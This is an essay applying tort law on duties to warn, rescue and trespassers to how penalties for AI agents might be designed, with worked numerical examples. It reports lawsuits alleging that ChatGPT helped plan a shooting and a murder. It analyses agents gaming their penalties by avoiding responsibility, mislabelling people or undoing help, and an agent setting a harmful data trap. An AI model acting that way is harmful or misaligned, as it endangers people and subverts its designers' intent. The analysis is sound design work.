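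The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning the victim or telling the police. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even though the therapist had never met the victim. The campus police had no such relationship with the patient or the victim, so the court found that they owed the victim no duty.

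States differ on whether a therapist's duty requires an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, partly because a general warning to the neighbourhood would have done little good. A 1985 California statute limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In 2016, Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never threatened.

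The Washington rule seems better where the therapist could do something besides warn the victim, such as changing the patient's treatment, because the patient is no less dangerous when the lack of a name makes a warning hard to deliver.

Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, objected that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, so some dangerous people would go without treatment. He also expected therapists to protect themselves by having more patients committed. The majority replied that confidentiality must give way when disclosure is necessary to avert danger to others. Clark's objection has some empirical support. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. States that adopted these laws may have differed in other ways, but the finding makes it hard to assume that more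 warnings mean fewer deaths.

### Suits against chatbot companies

Victims' families are now asking American courts to place a similar duty on OpenAI. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. As McIntyre reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, and the company closed her account in June 2025 without telling the police. She then opened another account. The plaintiffs claim that two employees reviewed the first account, thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected the recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.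 OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on California's rule for psychotherapists. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits. It denied any duty to warn the police and pointed out that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

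The lack of a licence may settle how California's rule for therapists applies, but it is a poor guide to whether there should be a duty. The court in *Tarasoff* cared that a therapist could recognise the danger and do something about it. OpenAI's stronger argument is that, unlike a therapist, who knows each patient, it has to pick out a few dangerous people from a huge number of users.

The company made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. But the suit also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities disclosed that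 the chatbot had told the gunman what time and place would maximise the number of victims. If that is right, the plaintiff can say that ChatGPT made matters worse, and she needs a special relationship only to argue that OpenAI should have warned somebody.

The same is true of a November suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, which alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband. The husband was an identifiable victim, as Tarasoff was, but the main complaint is about what the chatbot did.

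Several rulings in chatbot cases have decided other questions. On 3 December 2026 Judge Corley ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), but that order was about secrecy. Another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). The issue was whether the suit overlapped too much with a state court case. In May 2025 a judge let claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but those claims concerned harm to a user, not to an outsider. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) welcomed that ruling on behalf of the plaintiff.

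In September, OpenAI asked the California court to send the Tumbler Ridge suits to British Columbia, as Weichel reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). A Canadian judge could therefore decide whether there was a duty.

### The no-rescue rule as a baseline

The comparison in *Tindall* is an inaction baseline that starts before the agent takes up the activity. The judges themselves call it a "baseline". Let Vᵢ(b) be party i's expected welfare if the agent had never started, and Vᵢ(s′) be the party's expected welfare after what the agent actually did. The no-rescue rule then corresponds to a penalty of

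αᵢ × max(Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s′), 0).

This is Alamdari and colleagues' losses-only formula with a different baseline, so the agent gains nothing by helping and loses nothing by standing aside. For a party with whom the agent has a special relationship, the designer replaces the baseline with a required level of safety, Tᵢ:

αᵢ × max(Tᵢ − Vᵢ(s′), 0).

Suppose heavy rain opens a hole in the pavement outside the site. A fall loses 5,000 units, and the next person along has a 2% chance of falling, so that person's value is −100. With a coefficient of 1 and a required level of −20, the agent's score is as follows:

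| What the agent does | Cost | The person's value | Score for a stranger | Score with a special relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −100 | 0 | −80 |
| Puts out a cone | 4 | −60 | −4 | −44 |
| Puts out a barrier and lamp | 10 | −20 | −10 | −10 |

The agent does nothing for a stranger, but it puts out the barrier and lamp for an employee arriving for a shift. Suppose a neighbour was about to fence off the hole, which would have raised the stranger's value to −20, but went home because the agent arrived. The baseline is then −20, so the agent incurs a penalty of 80 for doing nothing, even for a stranger.

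A special relationship requires reasonable care, not perfect safety, so a designer can set Tᵢ with Hand's formula. The barrier and lamp cost 10 and prevent an expected loss of 80, so they count towards the required level. A steel plate would remove the remaining risk, but it would cost 500 to prevent an expected loss of only 20, so it would not count.

The designer should use whichever is higher, the required level Tᵢ or the baseline Vᵢ(b), rather than replace the baseline completely. Otherwise, if a patient's value would have been −5 without the agent and the required level is −20, the agent could make the patient 15 units worse off without penalty.

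Starting the baseline before the whole activity also helps clarify what counts as doing nothing. In Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, doing nothing meant letting the car crash. On the *Tindall* approach it means never having set out, so the agent is penalised for spilling the coffee. Likewise, if a human manager would have kept the floodlights on, an agent that took over the site is still penalised for letting the timer run out.

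But the approach has the same fault as the agent that lifted a vase off a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back. The police put out a sign and took it away, and the law treated the drivers as no worse off. If the sign had cut the drivers' expected loss from 100 to 60, a baseline of inaction at each step would impose a penalty of 40 for removing it. An agent that foresaw this penalty would have a reason never to put out a temporary sign. A designer might therefore reasonably accept the fault, provided the penalty covers people who have come to rely on the agent.

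### Which relationships an agent has

When people rely on an agent's help, withdrawing it can leave them worse off than if the agent had never helped. Suppose the workers carry torches at night, which keeps each one's expected loss at 30. The agent begins lighting a lamp whenever the trench is open. The expected loss falls to 10, and the workers leave their torches at home. One night the agent leaves the lamp off to save electricity, and a worker's expected loss rises to 100. Without the agent it would have been 30, so the no-rescue penalty is 70, and no special relationship is needed for it to apply.

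A false statement can do the same kind of damage. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have examined him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage, and the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital owed him a duty of care. A hospital agent that gave the wrong waiting time would make matters worse in the same way. It should also have to meet a required level of safety for patients, because the hospital has taken them into its care.

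Users are harder to classify. Someone who asks a chatbot to call an ambulance relies on it for their safety, while someone who asks it to translate a poem does not. If the chatbot says that help is on the way when it has not made the call, a friend who would have driven the patient to hospital may wait instead, as in *Kent v Griffiths*. The Restatement limits the duty in a special relationship to risks within the scope of that relationship, and a designer can do the same. An agent that manages someone's medicines would have a required level for overdoses but not for skiing accidents.

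The designer should fix these relationships in advance, because an agent that could avoid them would often score higher by doing so. Suppose the passer-by who collapsed outside the site has a value of −400. Helping reduces the agent's score by 10 and raises the passer-by's value to −50. But by helping, the agent takes charge of the passer-by, which sets a required level of −20, and it is penalized for the shortfall of 30. Helping therefore scores −10 − 30 = −40, while ignoring the passer-by scores 0, so the agent doesn't help.

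A small reward for helping strangers in an emergency would correct this. If the agent earns 0.2 units for each unit of improvement, helping the passer-by earns 0.2 × 350 = 70, which brings the score to 30. Vermont has had a comparable rule for people since 1967. The state can fine anyone who fails to give reasonable help to someone in grave physical danger, if they could have helped without danger to themselves.

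### Meddling and surveillance

A duty to protect people can also give an agent a reason to control them. Suppose a personal assistant has a required level of −20 for its user's physical safety. The user books a motorcycle ride that carries an expected injury of 30 units and would bring 50 units of enjoyment. The ride would put safety 10 units below the required level, so the agent can avoid a penalty of 10 by cancelling the booking.

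The designer can discourage this by keeping the no-rescue penalty for the user's overall welfare alongside the required level of safety. Without the agent, the user would have gone on the ride and been 50 − 30 = 20 units better off. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 20 for cancelling the ride and only 10 for letting it go ahead. It could still warn the user about the brakes.

A duty to protect outsiders from users has a further cost, because the agent or its operator has to find the dangerous ones. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning a killing. A monitoring system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. It therefore flags about 100,000 innocent people. If reporting a real plotter to the police has an even chance of saving a life worth 30,000 units, the average report is worth

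(9 / 100,009) × 0.5 × 30,000 ≈ 1.35 units.

If a false report causes an innocent user 20 units of fear and embarrassment, the operator should not send every flagged case to the police.

Human reviewers could make the reports much more accurate. If they cleared all but 100 of the innocent users and kept eight of the plotters, the average report would be worth about 1,111 units. But they would have to read the private conversations of about 100,000 people. The eight reports on plotters are worth 120,000 units, and the 100 false ones do 2,000 units of harm. If having a stranger read their conversations harms each person by 1 unit, the review does about 18,000 units more good than harm. At 2 units each, it does more harm than good. Neither calculation includes the harm of people no longer telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, as Justice Clark worried patients would do with therapists.

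A narrower duty would apply only to threats discovered in the ordinary course of the service, without searching everyone's conversations. California's requirement of a serious threat against an identifiable victim would further reduce false alarms, but the agent would then have no duty to report a user who planned to shoot strangers.

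## Trespassers

Entering land without permission has traditionally reduced the care a person is owed, whereas a special relationship increases it. A child taking a short cut across a building site and a thief looking for copper cable there are both trespassers, and under the old common law the site's owner owed neither of them reasonable care.

### Invitees, licensees and trespassers

Courts traditionally divided people on someone else's land into three classes. Fievet explains in *Breaking the Law and Getting Paid for It* (2009) that the duty the occupier (whoever controls the land) owed them depended on their class.

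| Class | Who belongs to it | On the building site | What the occupier owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitee | Someone there on business with the occupier | A driver delivering pipes | Reasonable care |
| Licensee | Someone with permission but no business purpose, such as a social guest | A friend bringing a worker supper | A warning of hidden dangers the occupier knows about |
| Trespasser | Someone with neither permission nor any other right to be there | The child and the thief | No wilful or wanton injury |

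Wilful or wanton conduct is worse than gross negligence but can fall short of meaning to hurt someone. In practice it often means recklessness.

Lawyers disagree about why landowners owe trespassers the least care. The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *Humphrey v. Glenn* (2005), said the rule exists because landowners cannot foresee trespassers, not because trespassing is wrong. A leading American textbook rejects that explanation and says owners should be free to use their land without the burden of protecting intruders. Henderson (2009), in *The Status of Trespassers on Land*, adds an economic reason: a trespasser can usually avoid injury by staying away more easily than the owner can prevent it.

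### The shotgun in the bedroom

The law gave even a thief some protection. Bertha Briney owned an Iowa farmhouse that had stood empty for about ten years, and intruders had repeatedly broken in during that time. She and her husband Edward boarded up the windows and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but Bertha persuaded him to lower it to the legs.

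Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the door, the gun blew away much of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine, then sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Human life and safety outweigh property in law, so nobody may use force likely to kill or seriously injure a person merely to protect belongings. If Edward had been standing in the room, he could not lawfully have shot Katko for opening the door, so he could not lawfully set up a machine to do it. A warning notice would not have made the trap lawful either.

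Justice Larson dissented. Both Brineys had testified that they only wanted to scare intruders, and he thought the jury should have decided whether they meant to injure anyone. That question matters less under Iowa's present statute on *Spring guns and traps*, which makes it a crime to set a trap for a person to spring if it can cause serious injury, whether or not the person who set it wanted to injure anyone.

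### Known, constant and child trespassers

The Restatement (Second), published in 1965, kept the general rule against liability to trespassers in section 333 but followed it with six sections of exceptions.

Sections 334 and 335 cover places where people constantly trespass. An occupier who knows this must carry out dangerous activities there with reasonable care, and must warn of deadly artificial hazards that trespassers are unlikely to notice. Sections 336 to 338 give similar protection to a trespasser the occupier knows is present, and also require care with forces the occupier controls, such as a moving machine. If the site agent sees the thief under a crane, it must take reasonable care for the thief's safety when lowering the load.

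Section 339 covers children. The *Trespasser Responsibility Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), restates its conditions:

- The occupier had reason to know that children were likely to trespass at that spot.
- An artificial hazard there put them at unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.
- The child did not discover the hazard or understand the danger.
- The hazard's usefulness and the burden of removing it were slight compared with the risk.
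- The occupier did not take reasonable care to protect the child.

The fourth condition resembles Hand's formula but is easier on the occupier, who has to act only when the burden is slight compared with the risk, not whenever it is smaller. If "slight" meant no more than a fifth, the occupier would have to act only when B ≤ 0.2 × P × L. The child's caring coefficient under the old law would then be about 0.2.

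*Humphrey* shows how much can depend on the wording of an exception. Two Missouri farmers strung a steel cable across a private road to keep trucks off their fields. They knew that people on four-wheelers still came in and that trespassers kept tearing down the warning signs. In October 2000 Eric Humphrey was looking for a short cut to a petrol station when he rode into the unmarked cable, which hit him in the face and neck. A jury put his losses at $100,000 and found each side equally at fault.

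The Supreme Court of Missouri agreed that landowners must warn constant trespassers of such dangers. But it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked the jury whether people "frequently" trespassed there, while the word in section 335 is "constantly".

### Common humanity in England

In *Addie v Dumbreck* (1929), the House of Lords held that a colliery company owed no duty of care to a four-year-old boy who died on its haulage wheel, although it knew that children played nearby. An occupier was liable to trespassers only for harm caused deliberately or with reckless disregard for their presence.

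The House of Lords abandoned that position in *British Railways Board v. Herrington* (1972). In June 1965 a six-year-old boy wandered away from his brothers in a public meadow and crossed a broken fence beside an electric railway. At one point the fence was only about ten inches high. The boy touched the live rail and was severely burned. Seven weeks earlier a train guard had reported children on the line.

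Lord Reid held that the railway had failed to act with common humanity. He thought an occupier owed trespassers less than the usual standard of care because, unlike a motorist who chooses to drive among other people, an occupier does not choose to have trespassers. The duty therefore depended on the occupier's own knowledge, ability and resources, and trespassers "must take the occupier as they find him". A large railway could easily inspect and mend its fence, but a poor farmer might be excused for not doing so.

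By that standard, the site agent would owe trespassers more than many human occupiers do, because it can watch every camera at once for almost no money, while a night watchman has to walk round the site.

The five judges in *Herrington* described the duty in different ways, and according to *Judges, child trespassers and occupiers' liability* this led to a Law Commission review in 1976. The *Occupiers' Liability Act 1984* then replaced the judges' rules for England and Wales. An occupier now owes a duty to a trespasser if three conditions hold:

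1. The occupier knows of the danger or has reasonable grounds to believe it exists.
2. The occupier knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the trespasser is near the danger or may come near it.
3. In all the circumstances, the occupier can reasonably be expected to offer some protection against the risk.

The duty is to take reasonable care to prevent injury, and in an appropriate case a warning is enough. The duty does not cover damage to property or risks the trespasser willingly accepted.

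The owner of the building site knows about the trench. If children regularly use the short cut and a cover is cheap, the owner has to protect them. The same conditions apply to the thief, whom the owner may well have reason to expect if cable has gone missing before. But a warning sign that might be enough for an adult thief wouldn't protect a child who can't read.

### Reasonable care for almost everyone

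California went further in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland, a guest in Nancy Christian's flat, cut the tendons and a nerve in his hand when a cracked tap handle broke. She had known about the crack but had not warned him. The California Supreme Court abolished the three classes, although Rowland was a licensee, not a trespasser. The court said that "a man's life or limb does not become less worthy of protection" because he entered without permission. Every occupier must act reasonably in view of the probability of injury to others. The injured person's status may still affect liability but does not decide it.

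Justice Burke objected in dissent that the old classes made the law predictable. He also thought it obvious that a shop owes more to its customers than to someone trying to get in after closing time.

One early case under the new rule concerned a student who died unscrewing the bulb of a street lamp outside his bedroom window. He had repeatedly asked the power company to move the lamp, and the company knew he had removed the bulb before. As Fievet recounts, he was technically trespassing on the lamp, but the court let a jury decide whether the company had been careless.

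The Restatement (Third) follows California with one exception. Section 51 requires occupiers to take reasonable care for everyone on their land, including most trespassers. Section 52 excludes flagrant trespassers, whose entry so offends the occupier's rights that the occupier does not owe them ordinary care. The occupier must still not injure them intentionally, wilfully or wantonly, and must take reasonable care if a flagrant trespasser appears to be in danger and is helpless or unable to protect himself.

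Assael (2014) summarises the drafters' reasons for the general duty in *FAQ: Trespasser Liability*. Exceptions had already brought the old law close to reasonable care, and occupiers who made their land safe for invitees would seldom have to do more for trespassers. Assael also quotes a Mississippi judge's example of two young men who drown in the same badly equipped pool at a block of flats. One lives there and the other is visiting a relative, and under the old classes only the resident's family can sue for negligence.

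Henderson counted only eight states with a single standard for everyone in 2009, and 42 jurisdictions (including the District of Columbia) with a separate rule for trespassers. New Jersey had a mixture of the two.

Many legislatures have since acted to keep the old rule. ALEC approved its model bill in 2010 and again in December 2023. A Michigan House staff analysis of the bill that became the state's *Trespass Liability Act* (2014) reported that at least 13 states had passed laws to keep their courts from adopting the new Restatement's approach. Supporters said the bill would preserve existing law and spare owners uncertainty, for instance about whether they had to check every tree for loose branches. Opponents said it would stop judges from adapting the law as society changed.

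Michigan passed the bill. In *Premise and Trespasser Liability*, the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for such laws, also lists measures in Texas, Wisconsin, South Dakota, Idaho and Montana. Montana was one of Henderson's eight states with a single standard, so that group has probably shrunk.

### The trouble with "flagrant"

The drafters deliberately left "flagrant" undefined. They treated a burglar as clearly flagrant and a child who strays next door while playing as clearly not, and left each state to draw the line between them. Some states might prefer a fixed rule that is easy to apply, while others might want a jury to consider all the circumstances. The drafters made the exception because they thought it would be unjust to make a careless owner compensate someone whose presence was an affront to the owner's rights.

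Henderson was responding to a 2008 draft, but his criticism also applies to the published version because it kept the undefined term "flagrant." He argued that trespassing does not come in degrees. Someone who crosses a boundary to admire the view may have complete contempt for the owner's rights, while someone who comes to attack the owner may regret having to trespass. Both knowingly enter without permission. The attacker is worse because of the purpose of the visit, so "flagrant" means undeserving. Henderson would have preferred a word like that, with rules for who qualifies, because otherwise judges and juries can decide on a whim who deserves care.

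Henderson was also puzzled by the exception for helpless trespassers. If a burglar's reason for coming makes him undeserving of reasonable care, why should he deserve it after falling into a pit? He thought the drafters had switched from fairness to efficiency without saying so.

Someone can lose a claim to precautions without losing a claim to rescue. It may be unfair to make an owner spend money in advance on protecting burglars, but calling an ambulance for one who is bleeding takes the owner little effort. A burglar can also avoid a danger by staying away, but he no longer has that option once he is injured.

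Christie (2011), in *A Comment on Restatement Third of Torts' Proposed Treatment of the Liability*, shared the worry about moral judgment and also found a problem with repeated trespass. Frequent trespassing helped trespassers under the older exceptions because it made injury easier to foresee, but under section 52 it can count against them as a sign of flagrancy. Christie asks about a commuter who often runs across someone's land to catch a train after the owner has told him not to. Up to a point, more crossings make him look more flagrant. After that, an owner who ignores a hidden danger in his path begins to look reckless, and the commuter regains protection.

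A penalty that copied section 52 could have the same fault. Suppose each crossing of the building site carries an expected loss of 0.5 units, and mending the fence would cost 8 units. The commuter's coefficient is 1 until the agent classes him as a flagrant trespasser, when it falls to 0.2.

| Crossings a year | Expected loss | Coefficient | Penalty if the fence stays broken | Does the agent mend it? |
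|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| 60 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | No |
| 200 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | Yes |

When the danger triples, the agent stops protecting him.

### Status as a coefficient

To follow the Restatement (Third), a designer would set the coefficient at 1 for everyone except flagrant trespassers and at some lower number m for them. The designer would also forbid the agent to harm anyone intentionally, whatever it might gain. If a flagrant trespasser was in danger and helpless, the coefficient for that person would return to 1.

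The trespasser's lower coefficient, m, often makes no difference, because a precaution taken for others protects the trespasser too. Suppose floodlights cost 3 units a night to run, a fall into the trench causes a loss of 5,000 units, and anyone on the site after dark has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling if the lights are off. The expected loss is 5 units per person. If a worker is there, the agent keeps the lights on, and a thief can see the trench too. If only the thief is there, the agent keeps the lights on when 5 × m is more than 3, which means m must be above 0.6.

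The designer should not lower m merely because thieves are hard to foresee, since the agent's forecast already accounts for that. If thieves came so rarely that the expected loss was 0.5 units a night, the agent would switch the lights off even with m = 1. Lowering m because thieves are rare would count their rarity twice.

The drafters' point about compensation does not justify a low m either, because an agent that leaves the lights on pays the thief nothing. The remaining reasons for a low m are the cost of the precaution and the feeling that an operator should not have to spend money protecting people who come to rob it. Courts deal with serious wrongdoing partly through the separate illegality defence.

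#### Why intended harm needs a ban

No coefficient can replace the rule in *Katko*. Suppose the operator loses 300 units a year to cable theft, and a hidden live wire would stop it. Each year the wire has a 5% chance of injuring an intruder, and an injury is a loss of 5,000 units, so the expected loss is 250. Even with a coefficient of 1, the agent installs the wire, because 300 is more than 250.

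A ban on intended harm would prevent this, but someone would have to work out what the agent intended. The agent might have predicted only that the wire would frighten people, much as the Brineys said of their gun. Iowa's statute suggests a simpler rule that forbids the agent to set anything for a person to trigger if it could seriously injure them. A reviewer can then check the agent's plan against this rule without knowing the agent's motives. The open trench is also dangerous, but it is there for pipes rather than to catch thieves, so the ordinary penalty applies.

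#### Why the minimum should be above zero

Setting m = 0 gives the agent a reason not to check its camera, as a cut-off on small risks does. Suppose seeing a thief about to fall would raise the thief's coefficient to 1. An agent that doesn't look switches off the lights and saves 3 units, while one that looks has to keep them on one time in 1,000 and saves 2.997 units on average.

With a minimum of m, not looking scores 3 − 5m. Looking scores higher when 5m is more than 0.003, that is, when m is above 0.0006, so even a small minimum gives the agent a reason to look if using the camera carries no deduction. With m = 0.2, looking would be worthwhile even with a deduction of up to 0.997 units.

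#### What helplessness changes

Raising the coefficient is not enough to make the agent help. Suppose the thief trips over his own ladder and lies outside in the cold with a broken ankle, facing a further expected loss of 40 units. He would have faced the same loss without the agent, so the no-rescue penalty is zero whatever his coefficient is.

The exception for helpless trespassers therefore has to work like a special relationship, with a required level of safety. Suppose that level is −5, and that sending a guard lowers the agent's reward by 10 units and raises the thief's value from −40 to −5. If the agent does nothing, the shortfall is 35. With a coefficient of 0.2 the penalty is only 7, so the agent leaves him there. Restoring the coefficient to 1 raises the penalty to 35, and the agent sends the guard.

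### Fixed classes or the agent's judgment

Henderson had made a similar complaint about *Rowland* decades earlier. He objected that the court abolished the classes but still let juries weigh a person's status as they pleased. He argued that if status matters, there should be rules about how. He would have had no procedural objection if the court had simply given trespassers the same protection as everyone else.

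His argument is even stronger for an agent, which can gain from its own classification. In the floodlight example, the agent loses 3 units by keeping the lights on for an ordinary trespasser. If it labels the same person flagrant and m is 0.2, it can switch the lights off for a penalty of 1. The agent gains 2 units from the label, whereas a juror gains nothing by calling someone flagrant.

A separate model could classify people, but it would still have to guess why they came. On camera, a man climbing the fence at night could be a thief or a worker coming back for his phone. In an Illinois case that Fievet describes, a boy hit by a train said he had gone onto railway land to hide from a gang. Henderson himself asks what should happen to someone who enters to commit a crime, changes his mind and gets hurt on the way out.

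Fixed classes based on conduct would be easier to check. California passed a statute of this kind in response to public anger over a burglar's lawsuit, according to the *Wake Forest Law Review*. It exempts owners from most liability to people who commit any of 25 listed felonies on their land. A designer could write a similar list, but the agent would still have to determine whether someone had committed one of the crimes, often within seconds and from poor video.

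A single coefficient of 1 for everyone avoids the problem. It also adds little expense, since in the floodlight example the operator spends an extra 3 units only on nights when trespassers alone are at risk. Fievet found that American courts tended to reach similar results in trespasser cases despite their different rules, which suggests that elaborate classes may not achieve much. Her evidence is limited because few states had many cases to compare, but a designer who wants separate classes still has to show that they are worth the mistakes they would cause.

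### An intruder in a computer system

Most AI agents don't control land, so a designer would have to define trespassing. The closest equivalent is entering, without permission, something the operator controls, such as a computer system. A looser definition that covered anyone unwelcome would be dangerous, because an agent might then reduce its concern for a competitor or a persistent journalist.

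Suppose an agent manages a building firm's computers, and someone signs in with a stolen password and starts copying drawings. The agent can end the session and change the password. It doesn't need to make the system convenient for the intruder or warn them that some of the drawings are out of date.

But suppose it could also plant a file that wipes any computer that opens it, the digital equivalent of a spring gun. In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) draws a similar comparison between *Katko* and machines that guard property. The analogy is imperfect, since Katko lost part of his leg and the intruder might lose only data. But the Supreme Court of Iowa quoted a treatise's rule that an occupier may use only the force reasonably necessary to repel a trespasser, and ending the session is enough to repel this one.

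A trap can also hit the wrong person. The Iowa court listed an earlier case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop. Similarly, the intruder may be working through somebody else's computer. If there is a 5% chance that it belongs to a medical clinic, and wiping it would cause the clinic's patients a loss of 20,000 units, their expected loss is 1,000 units. The patients have not trespassed, so that loss counts in full, however low the intruder's coefficient is.

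Even ending the session could be dangerous if the intruder had taken control of a crane. Cutting the connection mid-lift might drop the load on someone below, so the agent should first lower the load safely.

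## Injured wrongdoers

Mark Revill, like the thief on the building site, was a criminal as well as a trespasser. Early one morning in March 1988, Revill, aged 21, and an older companion broke into two car showroom cabins, set fire to one and stole two cars. At about two o'clock they tried to break into a brick shed on an allotment in Derbyshire, where William Newbery, aged 76, slept to protect his belongings from thieves. The noise woke Newbery, who loaded a shotgun, pushed the barrel through a small hole in the door and fired without being able to see who was outside. The shot went through Revill's arm and into his chest.

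Revill pleaded guilty to his offences that night, and a criminal court acquitted Newbery of wounding. Revill then sued. The trial judge accepted that Newbery had not meant to hit anyone but found him negligent. According to The Independent, the judge thought it would have been more sensible to turn on the light or shout. He valued Revill's injuries at £12,100 but found Revill two-thirds to blame, so he awarded him £4,033.

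Newbery appealed, arguing that a burglar should recover nothing. In *Revill v Newbery* (1995), the England and Wales Court of Appeal upheld the award. Lord Justice Neill reasoned that Parliament had already decided, in the Occupiers' Liability Act 1984, that an occupier cannot treat a burglar as an outlaw. Lord Justice Evans thought that denying people compensation for an injury was much more serious than denying them any gain from their crimes. Lord Justice Millett added that people may use reasonable force to defend themselves or their property, but that barring every burglar's claim would excuse any amount of force.

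### Sharing the blame

The judge reduced Revill's damages for contributory negligence, the English term for comparative fault. Until 1945, an English claimant who was partly to blame for an accident usually recovered nothing. A statute passed that year lets judges instead reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's share of responsibility.

The judge reduces the award only after finding a duty and a breach, so the reduction does not change how much care the defendant should have taken. If the judge had found Revill 90% to blame, the award would have fallen to £1,210, but firing blindly through a door would have been just as careless. Newbery could not have known the percentage when he picked up the gun, and knowing it should not have changed what he did.

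### Two reasons for refusing a claim

The illegality defence can completely defeat a claim that rests on the claimant's own serious wrongdoing. English judges trace it to a 1775 case about smuggled tea, in which Lord Mansfield explained that the court refuses to help the claimant because of what the claimant has done, not for the defendant's sake. A careless defendant may therefore avoid paying damages without deserving to.

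One reason for the defence is that people should not profit from their own crimes. In *Barker v. Kallash* (1984), a 15-year-old boy who was injured while building a pipe bomb sued a nine-year-old who had allegedly sold the firecrackers that supplied the gunpowder. The New York Court of Appeals rejected his claim, and Judge Jasen, concurring, relied on the principle that nobody may take advantage of his own wrongdoing. Pospis Law's *Decision to “Light Up Some Boom Booms” Precludes Recovery in Negligence* (2012) sets out the New York rule that a claim fails if the plaintiff committed a serious violation of the law and the injury was its direct result. It describes a later case in which the rule barred the claim of a man who had lost a hand when an illegal explosive device went off.

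That principle fits the facts badly, because damages for an injured hand would not have made the boy better off than if he had never built the bomb.

The Supreme Court of Canada took this point seriously in *Hall v Hebert* (1993). After both men had been drinking heavily, Hebert let Hall drive his powerful car. They tried to start it by rolling it down a road beside a steep slope, and it went over the edge, seriously injuring Hall. Hall's drunk driving was illegal, but the court allowed his claim and halved his damages because he had been careless. According to Alexi's *the ex turpi doctrine in the law of tort*, the Canadian defence applies only where damages would let someone profit from wrongdoing or escape a criminal penalty, and compensation for an injury does neither.

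Justice McLachlin based this limit on the second reason for the defence, consistency. If a criminal court fined Hall for drunk driving and a civil court ordered Hebert to reimburse the fine, the civil court would undo the punishment. Compensating Hall for his injuries would not undo a punishment, because no court had imposed the injuries as one.

### The three considerations in *Patel v Mirza*

English courts used to apply a more mechanical test, under which a claim failed if the claimant had to rely on their own illegal conduct to prove it. In a 1994 case, two women had put their house in one woman's name so that they could dishonestly claim welfare benefits. The other woman could still claim her share because the law presumed that she owned it, so she did not have to mention the fraud. If the law had presumed the opposite, she might have lost her share even though her conduct was the same.

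The UK Supreme Court replaced this test in *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Patel had given Mirza money to bet on a company's share price using inside information, which would have been a crime. The information never came, and Patel wanted his money back. All nine judges agreed that he could have it, since repayment would only return both men to where they had started. The majority set out three considerations for future cases:

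1. What is the purpose of the law the claimant broke, and would refusing the claim serve it?
2. Would refusing the claim weaken any other public policy?
3. Would refusal be a proportionate response to the wrongdoing?

Together they are meant to show whether allowing the claim would make the law inconsistent and so damage the legal system. Under the third, a judge looks at how serious and deliberate the wrong was, how central it was to the claim, and whether one side was much more to blame than the other.

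The second consideration can allow a claimant who has broken the law to succeed. In a 2014 case that anticipated *Patel*, a girl had come to Britain on false papers and worked in a family's home from the age of 14. Her employers abused her, did not pay her and eventually threw her out. The Supreme Court allowed her discrimination claim, partly because refusing it would have undermined the policy of protecting victims of trafficking.

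### A killer whom the jury acquitted

The hardest recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *Lewis-Ranwell v G4S Health Services (UK) Ltd* (2026). On 8 February 2019, police in Devon arrested Alexander Lewis-Ranwell, who had schizophrenia, on suspicion of burglary. They released him early the next morning. They arrested him again after he seriously injured an elderly man with a saw, and released him on the morning of 10 February. He was violent and erratic in custody. Mental health staff saw or spoke to him during both detentions and discussed a full assessment, but nobody arranged one. Later that day, he beat three elderly men to death in their homes under the delusion that they were paedophiles.

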